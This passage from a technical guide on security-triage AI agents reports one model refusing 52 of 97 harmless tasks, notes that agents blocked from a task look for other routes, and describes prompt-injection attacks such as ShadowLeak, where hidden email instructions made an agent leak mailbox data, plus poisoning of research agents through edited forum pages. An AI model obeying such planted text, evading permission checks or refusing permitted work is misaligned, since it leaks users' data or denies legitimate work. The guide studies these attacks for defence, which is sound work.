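The 100 runs repeat the same two extracts, so they measure how consistent each model is but not how many kinds of attack it would recognise. Because the full version also had more evidence than the baseline, the experiment shows that an agent has to query the logs but doesn't show whether prepared queries work better than free-form ones. Eilertsen and colleagues call the workflow a proof of concept and leave attacks on the models, including prompt injection, to future work.

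General code execution would let an agent decode a disguised script or join two logs in a way nobody had prepared for, but a program it runs can get around limits on individual tools. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) uses Git as an example. Git, which most developers use to track versions of their code, has so many options and settings that a model writing its own arguments can indirectly choose what code to run or where to send data, even if the software blocks the obviously dangerous options.

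Agent libOS, an experimental system for running agents, offers a fixed set of Git operations and accepts no web addresses from the model. Zhang concedes that an agent with separate permission to run general programs could still run Git with the full authority of the user's account.

Fixed queries are the best default for alert triage because the same types of alert come in every day and raise the same questions. Free-form queries can cover unusual cases, and the team can turn the useful ones into fixed queries. Any code should run on an isolated machine without a network connection, using copies of records the agent has already retrieved.

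### The path of one tool call

Suppose the model wants the employee's sign-ins between 09:00 and 10:00. The request then passes through five steps:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, here an account and two times.
2. Software checks that the tool exists and that each argument has the right type and a plausible value. It converts the account name and the times to a standard form.
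3. It checks whether this run has permission to read these records and whether any of the call budget is left.
4. It attaches the credential and runs the query, with a time limit.
5. It returns the records or a typed error, meaning an error from a fixed list such as "unknown tool", "invalid argument", "not permitted" or "timed out".

Conversion comes before the permission check because one account can have several spellings, and a rule written for one of them might not match another. Agent libOS uses the same order. It then repeats the permission check just before running the request, because a permission may have expired since the first check.

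The second step also catches requests for tools that don't exist. Eilertsen and colleagues include a sample output that requests a query called "timeline_alerts", which isn't on their list of available queries. The list may be incomplete, or the model may have made up the name. Software that accepts only listed names would reject the request in either case.

A failed query and a query that finds nothing both produce no records, so errors need explicit types. The workflow of Eilertsen and colleagues stores separately whether each query ran without error and whether it returned any rows. Incomplete results also need a label, such as "first 5 of 286".

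The type of error also determines what should happen next. The model can correct an invalid argument, and the software can repeat a log query that timed out. Repeating a visit to a suspicious link is riskier, because the first attempt may have reached the attacker's server before the connection failed. Agent libOS classifies such an outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the action automatically.

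When an agent gets a "not permitted" error, it needs a legitimate way to continue. Anthropic tells its evaluation partners to confirm that every test has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task as intended often look for other ways to complete it. The error message can therefore list what the agent is permitted to read in that run and include a reminder that it may leave the sub-question open.

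### Permissions as capabilities

A list of permitted tools can't let an agent read this employee's sign-in records while blocking it from reading the finance director's, because both requests use the same tool. Agent libOS can separate the two requests with capabilities. A capability is an entry, stored where the model can't change it, that gives one running agent certain rights over one resource. It can expire at a set time or after a set number of uses. For example, a capability could let the agent read the employee's sign-in records for that morning up to ten times within the next hour.

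Zhang separates the tools a model can see from the actions it is permitted to take. A tool's description helps the model write a request, and the software checks the agent's permission only when that request reaches the resource. The distinction matters most for agents that gain tools as they work, for example by loading new instructions or writing small programs. Such an agent can make new kinds of request, but its permissions over existing resources stay the same. If it starts a helper agent, it can pass on its own permissions or narrower ones.

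A request $r$ from a running agent $p$ goes ahead only if

$$\text{live}(p) \land \text{cap}(C_p, r) \land \text{ceiling}(M_p, r) \land \text{policyOrHuman}(p, r) \land \text{budget}(p, r) \land \text{primitive}(r)$$

An agent can act on a request only if it is still active and its capabilities $C_p$ cover the request. The request must also stay within $M_p$, the limits of the current task, which can be narrower than the capabilities. A fixed policy or a person must allow the request, and enough of the budget must remain. Finally, the action must go through one of the system's own operations, which check the exact resource.

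All six conditions must hold, so meeting one does not make up for failing another. Even if somebody approves a request to read the finance director's mail, the software blocks it if the agent has no capability for that mailbox.

Zhang tested the system on 33 scripted tasks that included forbidden actions. The full system carried out all 119 permitted actions and no forbidden ones. A simpler version that asked for confirmation in the code around each tool, but didn't check permission at the resource, let 20 forbidden actions through, as many as a version with no confirmation at all. Another version, which allowed or blocked whole categories of tools, also let 20 through and refused 15 of 24 permitted actions.

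When Zhang removed the approval step from the full system and kept the other checks, one task failed but no forbidden action got through. At least on these tasks, the permission checks prevented the harm and the approval step added no further protection.

Zhang wrote the tasks and deliberately made the comparison versions simple, so these results are weak evidence about rival products. The tests used scripts in place of a model, so they show that the software enforces its rules but not whether a security team would write the right ones. Another 12 runs with a real model produced no safety failures, but that is a very small sample. Capabilities also can't stop a misled agent from misusing a tool it has permission to use.

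### Separating investigation from response

An investigating agent can recommend a response, such as blocking an account or isolating a machine from the network, but carrying it out is a separate job. Nie and colleagues point out that an agent that summarises alerts poses different safety risks from one that changes access rights.

A separate program should hold the credentials for response actions and accept only a short form from the investigating agent, with fields for the action, the target and the supporting records. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends passing data between the steps of any agent system in fixed fields, because free text can carry an attacker's instructions from one step to the next.

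A sample verdict from Eilertsen and colleagues shows the danger of combining the two jobs. The model found the 286 failed logins, all to one account, and recommended resetting the password immediately. It gave the source as 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself. That address doesn't identify an outside attacker, and automatically blocking it could have cut off the server's internal traffic. In a report, the mistake does no damage, because an analyst will recognise the address.

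### Which actions need approval

Most responses need a person's approval because they interrupt somebody's work and are based on a conclusion that may be wrong. For example, isolating the payroll server on payday could do more harm than the intruder. A few responses can go ahead without approval under a fixed rule. Ending an account's open sessions is one of these, because an innocent employee only has to sign in again, while waiting for approval gives an intruder more time.

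An agent doesn't normally need approval to read logs that its narrow permissions cover. It makes sense for it to ask for approval before reading private messages, sending a file to an outside service or opening a live link, since nobody can undo these actions.

OpenAI is stricter about tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services. It advises developers to let users confirm every operation, including reads. This is reasonable when one person is watching one agent use an unfamiliar service, but it doesn't suit alert triage. With 100 alerts a day and 15 tool calls per alert, someone would have to review 1,500 calls a day. At 20 seconds each, that would take more than eight hours, so the agent would save the team little or no time.

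In practice, nobody would spend 20 seconds on each request. After several hundred harmless requests, a reviewer expects the next one to be harmless too and approves it without reading it. The approval is then a misleading formality, because the records show a human decision behind every action. Security teams already know this effect from alerts. Eilertsen and colleagues describe how analysts with too many alerts investigate only some of them and become more likely to overlook real incidents.

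Experienced reviewers also approve things without enough scrutiny. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Requests for approval should be rare, and each should show the exact action, its target and the evidence supporting the action. In Agent libOS, an approval applies to one precise request, and before running it, the software checks again that the target hasn't changed. For destructive Git operations, the permission works only once.

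The system can also let reviewers always allow a certain request. A tired reviewer will be tempted to choose this option, and doing so turns one hurried decision into a permanent permission. A security team should remove the option for anything that changes an account or a machine. If nobody answers a request, it should expire and the case should stay open.

### Tools for the sign-in case

The agent in the sign-in case can work with six fixed queries, all of them read-only. Its credential expires after an hour.

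| Permitted tool | What it returns | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in records | Time, method, device, address and session | This employee, since 08:00 |
| Device register | Whether the company knows a device | One device per call |
| Browsing records | Pages requested and forms submitted | This employee's laptop, from 09:00 to 09:30 |
| Page examiner | The fields on a page and where it sends them | Stored copies only, on an isolated machine |
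| Session activity | Changed mail settings, opened files and sent messages, without their text | The session that began at 09:14 |
| Address lookup | The network operator behind an IP address | A copy of the database inside the company |

Suppose the sign-in records show a device the company doesn't recognize. The model requests a list of all other accounts that signed in from the same IP address, in case the attacker has taken over more than one. A human investigator would probably do the same. The software returns "not permitted" because this run's capability covers only one employee's records. The agent adds the request to its report, and an analyst can then start a wider investigation with broader permissions.

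If the address does belong to an attacker, the refusal means that any other victims have to wait until the analyst reads the report. The team could reduce that delay by adding a seventh tool that returns only the number of other accounts that used the address. The number wouldn't show whether the address belongs to an attacker, because a mobile network can give many customers the same address. But a high number would be a reason for the analyst to open the case sooner, and the agent could report it without reading anyone else's records.

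## Reading evidence that an attacker may have written

Read-only tools stop an agent from changing accounts, but evidence that an attacker wrote can still distort its conclusions. An email can contain white text that a person won't see. A stranger can put a sentence into a web server's log, without breaking into anything, by changing the user-agent string that their browser sends. A malicious program can contain text that it doesn't need to run, and anyone can post on most forums. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found prompt injections on public web pages and in other online sources.

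### Orders and false evidence

Hostile text can contain instructions to the agent, such as to close the case or send a file somewhere. It can also contain false statements, for example that an IP address belongs to a well-known mobile network. An agent that believes such a statement gets the wrong answer even if it does its job exactly as asked. Defences against hostile instructions work by keeping instructions apart from data, so they do much less against false statements, which are part of the data.

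*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) aims to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it. Its six designs pursue this aim by restricting what the agent can do. Most of its examples concern actions such as sending mail or moving files. In alert triage, dismissing an alert is also a consequential action, and the agent can do it just by writing a verdict.

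### Training and filters

The easiest defences don't require changing the agent's design. Developers train the model to give text in tool results less authority than its own instructions. They can also mark untrusted text, repeat the task after it, or have a second model screen it before the agent reads it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that resistance to prompt injection varies widely between models. They divided the tools in AgentDojo, an existing prompt injection test, among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. With no defence outside the model, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may only reflect the attacks in this test. They cite a large exercise in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every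 leading model. Caution can also make a model less useful. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the test environment resembled an attack.

In security analysis, hostile text is often the evidence. A filter that deletes a suspicious sentence may delete the best clue in the case, because an ordinary sender has little reason to address a company's automated security tools. It is better for the filter to store the sentence, keep it away from the model that plans the search, and report the match as a reason to escalate. The filter will still miss some embedded instructions, and according to OpenAI's developer documentation, no automated filter can catch every case.

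### A reader without tools

The developer Simon Willison proposed a stronger design in 2023 that uses two models. The planning model calls tools but never receives untrusted text, while the reader model processes that text but has no tools. In the simplest version, the reader fills in a form with fixed fields, and ordinary software rejects any answer that doesn't fit, so an instruction in an email can't reach the planning model.

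For a suspicious mail, the form could have one field with five options for what the mail asks the recipient to do, and two yes-or-no fields. That allows $5 \times 2 \times 2 = 20$ ways to fill it in. An attacker who completely controls the reader can choose among those 20 but can't write a sentence of his own. The security team can check in advance what the agent would do with each of the 20, which would be impossible if the form had even one free-text field.

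The drawback is that the reader can report only what the form has fields for. A mail might quote a private conversation, which would suggest that the sender already has access to someone's mailbox, but the reader couldn't report this clue if the form had no field for it. Each document also needs its own model call if the team wants to stop one hostile document from affecting how the reader interprets the others.

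Values in the form can still be false. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens job applications. Hidden text in an application can't make the agent reject the other candidates, but it can make the reader report more years of experience than the applicant has. Ordinary software should therefore fill in every field it can, such as a link's address, which it can copy from the mail without using a model.

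### A plan fixed before reading

The agent can also list all its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and software can then refuse any other call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in a calendar entry can't make the assistant send a second email or choose another recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

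This design conflicts with deep research, where each result is supposed to guide the next search. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries a database, and note that keeping the results away from the model also stops it from judging whether it has enough data to answer. A plan can contain branches, such as "if the sign-in came from an unknown device, retrieve the session's activity". Hostile data can then affect which branch the agent takes but can't add a new one. This only partly protects alert triage, because an attacker just needs to steer the agent into the branch that ends in "dismiss".

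A fixed plan also depends on a carefully worded request. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports two successful attacks on a task in which the agent was told to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The agent wrote a program that carried out any instructions in the file, so hostile ones became part of the plan. A security team could make the same mistake by telling an agent to follow a procedure on an internal page that many people can edit.

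### Tracking where data may go

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, combines a separate reader with a fixed plan and tracks where each piece of data came from. It works in five steps:

1. The planning model sees only the trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the software sends the text to the reader. It stores the answer as a variable whose content the planning model never sees.
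4. The software labels each value with its sources and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, describes.
5. Before each tool call, the software compares these labels with a security policy and blocks the call if they conflict.

If the software computes a value $v$ from inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the labels have to combine. The new value has all the sources $S$ of its inputs, but only the readers $R$ whom every input allows:

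$$S(v) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} S(x_i), \qquad R(v) = \bigcap_{i=1}^{n} R(x_i)$$

A summary of a public web page and a confidential mail is therefore as confidential as the mail. A policy can keep it out of a web search query even if the model has completely reworded it.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. When Peters-Gill and colleagues later ran 112 industrial maintenance and data tasks with five models, however, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact output format to every tool's description to get reasonable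 results.

CaMeL's policy checks seem to provide much of its protection, but also to cause much of the drop in completed tasks. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL without the checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, so the full system may lose more than the 21.6 points they measured.

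CaMeL was designed for one agent, but many research systems use a lead agent that gives tasks to helpers. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. A hostile database entry passed through the first agent and the coordinator as data, without affecting their plans. The coordinator's program then inserted the entry into a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated everything in a request as trusted, so it sent confidential data to an outside address.

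Their remedy separately sends instructions and data between agents, and the software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the remedy. In the other test, the remedy lowered task success by a further 3.2 points.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested similar designs against false data. Its 108 attacks made a model treat an outsider's text as part of a trusted field.

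| Design | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
| Plan fixed in advance | 40.7% |
| Separate reader (CaMeL without policies) | 25.0% |
| Data tracking (CaMeL with policies) | 23.1% |
| Strict data tracking | 0% |

Strict tracking also follows indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value determines which branch of a program runs. The policies in this test covered the agent's final answer as well as its tool calls. The paper acknowledges that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

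In alert triage, strict tracking would block almost every verdict, because nearly every case depends partly on something an outsider supplied. A workable policy would treat escalation and dismissal differently, as the stopping rule does. It could let an outsider's text support escalation but never dismissal. An attacker could still cause false alarms this way, which would waste analysts' time but not hide the attacker.

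### Keeping private data away from the web

An agent can leak private data through a web search by mistake or because an attacker tricked it. OpenAI's documentation gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and searches the web. An attacker hides an instruction on a web page to include a customer's record in the next search, and the agent sends the record outside the company as part of its query.

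Both tools in this example only read, so read-only is a poor test of whether a call is safe. The test should be whether the call sends text to someone outside. Yet the same documentation requires developers to turn off approval for individual calls in deep research, partly because reviewing read-only actions adds less value.

When sensitive data is involved, OpenAI recommends splitting the work into two runs. The first searches the public web without access to private data, and the second can read the private data but has no web access. Hostile text from the first run may still influence the second, but the second run cannot send the data to the attacker.

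Security investigations often need the opposite order, because the logs reveal which addresses to look up. In the sign-in case, the alert already contains the new IP address, so a first run could look it up before the agent reads any logs. If the second run finds another address, it can pass it to a separate program that checks that it is an IP address and looks it up, so the model never writes a query that leaves the company. OpenAI also advises developers to check the format of tool arguments, log every call, and consider using a second model to block calls that seem to leak data.

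Links in the finished report need checking too, because an address can contain private data. Opening the link, or even displaying an image from it, sends that data to whoever runs the site.

ShadowLeak, an attack that the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025, shows what happens without staging. It worked against ChatGPT's deep research agent when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked the agent to research the mailbox, it read the instructions and sent personal details from other messages to the attacker's site. The user didn't have to click on anything, and because the requests came from OpenAI's servers, the user's employer couldn't have seen them on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings.

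The mailbox in ShadowLeak held both the private data and the hostile text, so separating trusted from untrusted sources wouldn't have helped. Running the agent without web access would have helped, because it could have read the hostile instructions but not carried them out.

OpenAI described another remedy in January 2026, for agents that do need to open links. The agent can open an address automatically only if a separate index of the web lists that exact address as public. The index has no access to users' conversations, so it is very unlikely to contain an address that includes somebody's private data. For any other address, the agent must find another source or the user must approve the visit after a warning.

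The same rule would help with suspicious emails. A link made for a single target probably won't be in the index, so the agent won't open it and reveal the investigation. But a public page can still contain false claims or hostile instructions. An attacker with many public pages could also learn a little from which ones the agent opens.

### False evidence on public pages

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied false evidence that contains no instructions. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software and restaurants, through three open research systems that used the small model GPT-4o-mini to write. Between 17% and 23% of the pages these systems retrieved came from sites where the public writes the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The same pages often came up for different questions on a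 topic, so an attacker could influence many reports by editing one page.

The researchers intercepted the search results to avoid putting false information on the real web. Whenever a chosen page came up, their software added about 13 words to the short extract the agent saw, recommending an invented product or business. They then counted how many reports named that product or business.

| System | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports naming the invention, one page altered | Reports naming the invention, three pages altered |
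|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 32.8% |

The paper's summary gives higher figures for altering one page, 38% to 51%, which count only the runs that retrieved that page. The attack still worked when the systems read whole discussion threads and the false text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved. In a separate test, Co-STORM's reports named a nonexistent substance for 46 of 460 questions about medical supplements.

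None of the questions concerned a security alert, and the models in current commercial products are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test those products without publishing false content, so they counted citations instead. Pages written by the public made up 12.1% of citations in Google's deep research product and 0.4% in OpenAI's. Threat-intelligence work is probably still exposed, since it relies on similar web searches and attackers have good reason to influence what people write about their tools.

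The defences Zhang and colleagues tried had little success. Software that looks for unnatural text failed because the false passages were more fluent than the genuine posts. Comparing finished reports didn't help either, since the attack changed only a sentence or two. Blocking eight public-content sites in Co-STORM did stop attacks through those sites, and it lowered the average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they point out that the score is not very sensitive to the choice of sources. The loss could be larger in security, because victims may first describe a new attack on a forum.

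### Source weighting and independent corroboration

Instead of blocking a source, an agent can give it less weight. Probability theory shows how much weight is reasonable. Let $H$ be the harmless explanation and $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ pieces of evidence that are independent of one another under each explanation. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid e_1, \ldots, e_n)}{P(\neg H \mid e_1, \ldots, e_n)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid H)}{P(e_i \mid \neg H)}$$

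Each fraction in the product measures how much one piece of evidence favours the harmless explanation. Suppose a forum post saying that an IP address belongs to a mobile network appears for 60% of harmless addresses and 20% of hostile ones. The post then multiplies the odds that the address is harmless by 3. Three independent posts multiply the odds by 27, but three copies of one post multiply them by only 3. If an attacker can post the same statement whenever he likes, it becomes about as likely for hostile addresses as for harmless ones, so the fraction falls to about 1 and the post barely changes the odds.

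How much weight an agent should give a statement depends on who could have written it, and this can vary within a single record. In a web server's log entry, the server supplies the time and the IP address, but the visitor supplies the description of the browser. An agent that trusts the whole entry because it comes from the company's own log gives the visitor's words too much weight.

Corroboration helps only if the attacker can't write both sources. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the attacker could have altered three pages as easily as one, and altering three made the attack more effective. Asking a second research agent may not help much either. Co-STORM and STORM had 37 recurring public-content pages in common, so one false post could mislead both. A record from the network operator or the company's own device register corroborates a forum post better than more posts do.

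### DeepResearchGuard

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepResearchGuard, which adds a model-based check at four stages: the user's request, the research plan, the retrieved pages and the final report. At every stage except retrieval, the checking model rates the severity of any problem from 1 to 3. Severity 3 stops the run or, at the planning stage, can force a new plan. Lower severities lead to a rewrite. At the retrieval stage, the model instead scores pages for helpfulness, authority and timeliness, and gives malicious pages the lowest possible score. If the model's confidence is low, the system refers the decision to a person.

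Huang and colleagues tested the system on 828 queries with five underlying models. Defence success, their measure of how well a system handles harmful material, rose by an average of 16.53 percentage points, to between 54% and 61%. Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, fell from 13–16% to 6–7% for four of the models but rose from 4% to 6–7% for the fifth.

The checks on requests and reports cover crime, sexual content, hate, misinformation, privacy violations, profanity, requests that would overload the system, and badly formed or meaningless text. The check on plans looks for breaches of safety policy, departures from the user's instructions, invented facts and poor reasoning. The list for retrieved pages includes malware, phishing, instructions for illegal acts, unsupported fake news and deceptive marketing, but it has no separate category for text that gives the agent orders.

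Most of DeepResearchGuard's benefit came from checking the user's request. In a test that added the stages one at a time, the request check, added first, raised defence success from 32.4% to 45.1%, while the check on retrieved pages added only 1.7 points. The page check detected 11% to 35% of malicious references, depending on the model and the measure. In alert triage, the request comes from a trusted system and the danger is in the evidence, so a security team would most need DeepResearchGuard to catch malicious evidence, which is where it is weakest.

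Its page scores also suit ordinary research better than security work. A phishing page gets the lowest score, although it may be the main evidence in a case. For other pages, the system averages scores for helpfulness, authority and timeliness. A forum post with scores of 5, 1 and 5 gets 3.7, while an older official page with 3, 5 and 2 gets 3.3. A security team should treat authority as a separate requirement, so that a high score for timeliness can't make up for an unreliable author.

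### The mail in the sign-in case

None of the agent's six queries returns the text of the mail the employee received. Suppose the team adds a tool that can read only that mail, and the mail contains the line about an approved training exercise. That line is both an order to call the mail harmless and a false statement, and the designs treat the order differently from the false statement.

| Design | The order to call the mail harmless | The false statement about an exercise |
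|---|---|---|
| Training and filters | The model will often ignore it, and a filter may report it | The model may accept it as a fact |
| Reader with fixed fields | It can't reach the planning model | The reader may enter "training exercise" as the mail's purpose |
| Plan fixed before reading | It can't cancel a planned query, but it can affect the verdict if the model that writes the verdict sees it | It can affect the verdict in the same way |
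| Data tracking | It can't change the program | The label shows that an outsider wrote it, and a policy can stop it from supporting dismissal |
| No route to the web | The agent can still obey it, but no data can leave | No effect |

The reader's form needs careful wording. If the reader had to record whether the mail is harmful, the attacker could answer the agent's main question. The reader can instead record whether the mail *claims* to be part of an exercise, which is visible in the text. The attacker can still make the reader give the wrong answer, but neither answer counts towards dismissal.

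The agent can then check the claim against the company's list of exercises, which the sender can't edit. The list should give the date and sending address of each exercise, since an attacker may know that the company runs them. If the mail isn't on the list, the false claim is a strong reason to escalate. If it is on the list, the exercise explains the mail and probably the link, but the agent still has to find out who signed in at 09:14.

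## Recording evidence so that each claim can be traced

Suppose the agent's report on the sign-in case contains the sentence "The attacker passed the second factor". The second factor is the code or phone prompt that the company requires in addition to a password. An analyst who doubts this sentence needs to know which log entry the agent relied on, which query returned it, and whether the entry mentions an attacker. If the agent left only a finished report, the analyst has to repeat the search. Nie and colleagues conclude from their review that the behaviour of security agents isn't yet auditable.

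An evidence ledger, a list with one record for every tool call, solves part of this problem. The software that runs the calls also writes the records, so the model can't list a query that never ran or leave out one that returned inconvenient results.

### The evidence record

Each record needs seven fields, shown here with the record of the 09:14 sign-in as an example:

| Field | Contents | Example |
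|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A label that no other record in the case has | E1 |
| Source | The system that answered | The company's sign-in records |
| Query | The exact request that the software ran, without the credential | This employee's sign-ins from 09:00 to 09:30, local time |
| Time | When the query ran, with the time zone | 09:41:07, UTC+1 |
| Outcome | Whether the query worked and whether the result is complete | One row, complete |
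| Stored passage | The source's own words | "09:14:22 sign-in: success; second factor: passed" |
| Checksum | A short code that software computes from the rest of the record | 64 letters and digits |

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes only four fields for a source: an identifier, a web address or similar reference, an excerpt and a time. These are enough for a published paper, which any reader can look up, but the result of a log search also depends on the exact query. An analyst who sees the query can notice a misspelt name or a wrong hour.

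The stored passage should be copied word for word from the source, because models introduce errors when they summarise. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) examined research systems in which several models pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts copied from single pages had lost context they needed. In the notes that another model wrote from several pages, 70.8% of the sampled sentences contained an invented statement or a citation error.

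Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's report-writing model the extracts instead of the notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Both figures have standard errors of about 4 points, so chance could account for some of the gain. The share of citations that supported their claims rose from 87.6% to 94.1%.

### Empty results and failed queries

A query that runs correctly and finds nothing is some evidence that the event didn't happen, and its strength depends on how likely the log was to record the event. Suppose the laptop's log captures 90% of the forms an employee submits. An empty result then has a probability of 0.1 if she submitted her password on a fake page, and close to 1 if she didn't. Finding nothing therefore divides the odds that she submitted it by about 10, or by about 2 if the log captures only half of all forms.

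A query that times out provides no evidence about the form, because a slow database is equally likely in both cases. If the record stores "no results" both for a timeout and for a completed search that found nothing, a reader can't tell whether to leave the odds alone or divide them by 10. The outcome field should therefore keep any error types and incomplete-result labels that the software returned with each call.

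*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a link-checking tool that makes a similar distinction. It labels each link as live, dead (the page is gone but an archive has a copy), probably invented (no page and no archived copy), or unknown (for example, because the site blocked automated visitors). Between 10% and 20% of the links in the models' final answers were unknown. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. A tool that treated every failed visit as a missing page would have rejected hundreds of good links.

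### An append-only ledger

If the agent repeats a query that timed out and gets a result, the software should add a new record and leave the old one in place. Anyone reading an earlier draft can then see that its author didn't yet have the result. Corrections should also be added as new records. If a record has the wrong time zone, it stays in the ledger, and a later record gives the right time zone and refers back to the original.

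Many research agents instead keep a summary that a model rewrites as the search goes on. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin et al., 2026) sorts this summary into trusted facts, claims that other sources contradict, and uncertain claims with a note on what to check next. When the agent's working text gets too long, a small model rewrites the summary from the full history, and the agent continues from the new summary. Such a summary is a sensible way to plan the next search, but the agent can reuse trusted facts without checking them again, so one claim wrongly listed as trusted can affect everything that follows. A security agent can use such a summary if every entry cites ledger records that no model can edit.

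Checksums let software detect changes to the ledger. If $r_i$ is the content of record $i$ and $H$ the function that computes a checksum, each record's checksum can also cover the one before it:

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

The two bars mean that the software joins the two texts before computing the checksum. If somebody alters E2, its checksum and those of the records after it no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole ledger could recompute every checksum, so the software should send the latest one to a separate system.

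A matching checksum proves only that the record hasn't changed since the software stored it. If the intruder had altered the sign-in log before the agent searched it, the ledger would contain the false entry and the checksum would still match.

### Five records from the sign-in case

After five calls, the ledger in the sign-in case could look like this:

| Record | Source and query | Outcome | What the result shows | What it leaves open |
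|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Sign-in records, 09:00 to 09:30 | Complete | The 09:14 sign-in succeeded and passed the second factor | Who signed in |
| E2 | Browsing records, pages requested | Complete | The employee's laptop opened the link at 09:02 | What the page contained |
| E3 | Browsing records, forms submitted | Empty | The laptop's log contains no submitted form | Whether the log captures every form |
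| E4 | Address lookup for the new IP address | Complete | The address belongs to a hosting company, which rents out servers | Who was using the server |
| E5 | Session activity, changes to mailbox rules | Timed out | Nothing | Whether the session forwarded mail to an outsider |

E4 counts against the explanation that the employee signed in over her phone's mobile connection, because a mobile operator would normally own that address. It doesn't rule out an innocent sign-in, since some services that hide a user's location also run on rented servers.

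A careless report could combine E3 and E5 into "no evidence of password theft or mail forwarding". E3 is weak evidence against password theft on that laptop. E5 provides no evidence for or against forwarding, so that sub-question stays open until a query succeeds.

### Four checks on a claim

Besides citing a record, every claim in the report should quote the words it relies on. It can then go through four checks, starting with the cheapest:

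| Check | Who can settle it |
|---|---|
| The cited record exists | Software |
| The quoted words occur in it | Software |
| The passage supports the claim | A person, or a model with some risk of error |
| The author considered contrary records | A person or a model, using a list that software prepares |

A simple lookup can confirm that a record exists, but reports that cite web pages often fail the equivalent test. Rao and colleagues found that between 3% and 13% of the links cited by ten systems didn't work and had no archived copy, so the pages had probably never existed. The rate was 13.3% for Google's deep research product and 3.5% for OpenAI's. When given a link checker, three models reduced non-working links to below 1% of their citations. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the checker had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links still didn't work. Software should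 therefore reject a claim with a bad citation instead of only warning the model.

The quotation check is also a simple search. The software should ignore differences in spacing and require a minimum length, because a quotation as short as "success" would match almost any sign-in record. Even an exact and fairly long quotation proves only that the record contains those words. Suppose the report states "The employee passed the second factor at 09:14" and quotes "second factor: passed" from E1. E1 exists and contains those words, but a fake sign-in page may have relayed her code to someone else, so the record doesn't show who used it.

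Deciding whether a passage supports a claim requires interpreting both. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of research reports, instructs model judges to grade claims as supported, partly supported, contradicted, or having insufficient material. A claim is partly supported if the source supports only one component of it. For example, E2 partly supports "the employee opened the link and gave away her password". Splitting such a claim in two makes it easier to judge.

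Model judges are useful but not reliable enough to settle important claims alone. Hirsch and colleagues compared their model-based method with human judgements of 50 sentences, and the labels matched in 76% of cases. A security team could use a model judge to sort the background claims and have a person read every passage that the verdict depends on.

Software can list every record the report doesn't cite, so that a reviewer can check for contrary evidence. If the report calls the sign-in harmless and doesn't cite E4, the reviewer will see E4 on that list but still has to decide whether it matters. The list can't include evidence the agent never looked for, which is why the sub-questions have to be complete.

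A claim can pass all four checks and still be false because its source is wrong, for instance when an attacker wrote the page. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that no current benchmark covers the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the source passage and the source's reliability. Later edits can also invalidate a check that a claim has already passed. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) cites evidence that revising a report can satisfy new feedback but damage the report's citations. The software should repeat the first two checks after every edit and send any changed claim back for judgement.

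### Compulsory quotation in Holmes

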